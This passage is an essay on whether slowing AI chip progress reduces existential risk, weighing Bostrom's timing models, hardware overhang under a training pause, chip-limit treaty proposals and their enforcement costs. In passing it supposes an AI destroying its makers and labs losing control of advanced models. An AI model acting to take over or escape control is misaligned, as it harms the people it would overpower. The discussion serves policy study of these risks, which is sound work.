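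Small projects benefit from cheaper chips, but much more from better algorithms, so limiting chips alone would do little to keep them from gaining abilities that large developers already have.

### The Great Filter and the benefits of cheap computing

*Superintelligence 27* also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom had underestimated the risk of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard. People call this step the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations like ours. Amodei argued that AI is unlikely to be the cause, because an AI that took over a planet would probably spread through space itself, and we would be able to see it. Other dangers, perhaps unknown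 ones, would then be greater than Bostrom assumed.

This is a weak reason to want faster chips. The filter may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. Readers of the post added that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. Even if other dangers are large, building superintelligence earlier helps only if it reduces them. The argument was also a reason to expect AI to be harder to build than people thought, but progress since then is evidence against that.

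Bostrom acknowledged that better hardware had made the internet possible, but he thought existing hardware was probably good enough for most applications that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei's other objection was that people in the 1800s or the 1960s might have thought the same about their machines, and they would have been wrong.

Some benefits appear suddenly, once computers pass a certain speed. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which works only because its detectors, communications and controls can together stop trains before the shaking reaches them. Such thresholds make it hard to know what people would lose if chip progress slowed. But Sandberg also warns that fast automated systems can act before anyone can check or correct them.

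### The interests of people alive now

Delaying superintelligence has a downside for people alive today that counts for almost nothing from the impersonal standpoint. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines what would be best for existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

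In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the probability that it kills everyone is x, building it at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The case for haste is much weaker if the alternative is building it a little later. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, waiting another year increases life expectancy as long as it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. A seven-month delay from halting chip progress would have to lower the risk by a little over one point to do the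 same.

Bostrom also accounts for diminishing returns to long life, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and changing rates of safety progress. The best delay is still usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the advanced system and can test it, so in many of his scenarios they should build it quickly and then pause before releasing it. This is a reason not to slow chip progress, which would mostly add time before the system exists, when researchers have only weaker ones to study.

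The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent under present conditions. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he did not endorse a standpoint that counts only existing people, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Even that standpoint gives a reason for caution, because people have more to lose from a catastrophe once they have a fair chance of living much longer by other means (*Superintelligence 27*).

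### Brain emulation and designed AI

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen had a narrower reason than Bostrom for slowing hardware. Branwen wanted to know whether a slowdown could change which came first, AI that people design from scratch or whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and simulate it on a computer.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain range from 10¹⁸ operations per second, for a model of how groups of neurons behave, to 10⁴³, for a simulation of individual molecules. Branwen thought that emulation depended mainly on hardware, and designed AI mainly on better algorithms and mathematical insight. If so, slower hardware progress would make designed AI more likely to come first, slower software progress would favour emulation, and slowing both might only postpone both.

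Someone who thinks emulations are the more dangerous kind would therefore want slower chips. Branwen noted that many people regarded them as dangerous, but called the question contentious and did not try to settle it. Bostrom considered three reasons emulations might be safer: people understand human minds better than artificial ones, an emulation might inherit human values, and the transition might be slower. He had doubts about all three, and worried that research on emulation would produce AI that copied parts of the brain without anyone understanding how they worked. Even if emulations were safe, a second transition, to designed AI, could still follow.

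Progress since then has made this argument mostly irrelevant in practice. About 400 of NVIDIA's B200 chips can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, yet nobody has emulated a human brain, so hardware was not the only obstacle. Designed AI has meanwhile used enormous amounts of computing power to get far ahead of brain emulation, so slower chips would now delay it rather than clear the way for it.

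### Pausing AI while chips improve

Hardware overhang is computing power that AI developers could use but do not yet. A pause in AI training could create an overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years while everything else continues. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer could buy in the year after the pause than in the year before it.

| What continues during the five years | Increase in effective compute |
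|---|---|
| Chips improve 1.3 times a year, with the same budget | 3.7 times |
| Chips improve 1.5 times a year, with the same budget | 7.6 times |
| Purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, through better chips and higher spending | 98 times |
| The same purchases, and algorithms improve threefold a year | about 24,000 times |

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could do harm. Once the pause ended, developers could train far more powerful systems within months, before the world had learned from the weaker systems in between. If the pause lasted long enough, dangerous AI might run on consumer hardware, which no government could control. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that an overhang would increase the number of organisations able to build superintelligence. It considers having large, well-funded companies keep buying the best hardware so that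 one of them builds superintelligence first, but notes that this might leave less time for safety research.

Better chips alone would cause only a modest jump. The computing used in training grew about 4.5-fold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so a 3.7-fold increase equals about ten months of ordinary growth and a 7.6-fold increase about sixteen. A five-year pause would still leave AI well behind its old path. Higher spending and better algorithms produce most of the increase in the lower rows, so extending a pause to algorithm research would prevent much more of the overhang than extending it to chip research.

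Growing compute can even make a pause safer, according to a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. Without a pause, it puts the risk of losing control at 75 percent. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk under any one of them.

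Suppose a lab pauses for the first twelve months and learns nothing about safety, while its compute quadruples. It then passes through each later stage faster and spends less time running its most dangerous models, so the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points. If compute did not grow, the same pause would only add risk, because the lab would run its current model for another year and then continue at the old pace. A pause that begins after about month 13 also increases the risk, because the model in use by then is more dangerous.

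This result assumes that doubling the speed of development exactly doubles the monthly risk from building stronger models. If the risk rises more steeply than that, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful. But a lab does not have to catch up. After a year in which its compute quadruples, it can return to its original pace using one eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for customers or safety research. In the model, a year's pause with more safety research, followed by development at the original pace, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A rule that limited how quickly developers could use their spare compute would remove much of the danger of an overhang.

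A pause would also reduce the demand that pays for better chips. If learning curves hold even partly, chips would then improve more slowly. If they improved by a factor of 1.15 a year instead of 1.3, they would be only twice as good after five years. How far demand would fall depends on the rules. AI companies could still buy chips to serve customers, and they might stock up if they expected the ban to end on a known date. Governments could also include chips in the pause.

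### Proposals to limit AI chips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the broadest proposal, a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, the ban would also cover research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure that supports such AI.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and control exports of chips and the materials and machines used to make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Running at 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take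 about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

The agreement tracks chip production but does not freeze chip technology, so it would become harder to enforce over time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the same computing power will cost about $36,000 after ten years. At a factor of 1.5, it will cost about $9,000. The limit would then apply to small companies and some individuals. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. A halt that long would probably have to slow chip progress as well.

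The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as about a decade of slower, more transparent development. The plan is meant to give researchers time to make AI reliable and to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power. If chips' computing power per dollar improved by 30% a year throughout the delay, the same money would buy about 14 times as much computing power by the end.

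Other proposals would restrict how companies use chips without limiting the chips themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* analyses an AI Futures Project option that would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. IFP, a US think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and, if that research passes a set threshold, giving companies incentives to move staff and compute to new applications or safety work. Such rules would cost the rest of the economy less than a limit on chips, but inspectors would have to check how companies use their computers as well as how many they have.

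### The power needed to enforce a limit

Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. Whoever ran that apparatus would decide who could use a resource that most of the economy needs. A government already weakening its courts and elections could use that power against its opponents, and a permanent dictatorship might be as hard to reverse as an AI catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk but think the present course creates more.

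Supporters of chip limits often compare them with controls on nuclear fuel, as Berglas did. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check a power plant without watching anyone who uses its electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many people, so inspectors may have to look at what users are doing to find out whether a group of chips is training a forbidden model.

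Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and later adding tamper-resistant hardware that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Nobody has yet shown that such hardware can do this without revealing users' data, but if it could, the objection would be much weaker.

A limit on chip progress would need much less surveillance, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Regulators would still have power over the whole industry, and everyone who uses computers would share the burden, including people who have nothing to do with AI.

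### Facts that would decide between the sides

Slowing chip progress is worthwhile only if safety researchers can use the extra time well, and nobody has measured how much a month of their work reduces the danger. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, they have to cut the danger by a factor of 57 to bring the monthly risk below about 5 percent. This takes about 17 months if a lab devotes all its compute to safety research, or about 34 if that research is half as productive. Researchers could begin to narrow this range by recording how much known faults decline across successive models for a given amount of safety work.

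The effect of slower chip progress also depends on how quickly AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Slower hardware would delay AI only slightly if a company with constant compute kept finding better algorithms at the old rate. But if the company's progress slowed, as Whitfill's model predicts, limiting hardware would be a much more effective way to control AI development.

The danger of an overhang depends on how chip sales respond when governments restrict training. If most AI chips are already used to run models for customers, sales would stay high and the overhang would grow quickly. Public data on how companies divide their compute between training models and running them would help settle this before anyone tries a pause.

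People who agreed on all of these facts could still disagree about how long to delay chip progress. Someone who counts future generations equally would accept decades of delay for a small reduction in extinction risk, while someone who counts only people alive now would usually accept a few years at most.
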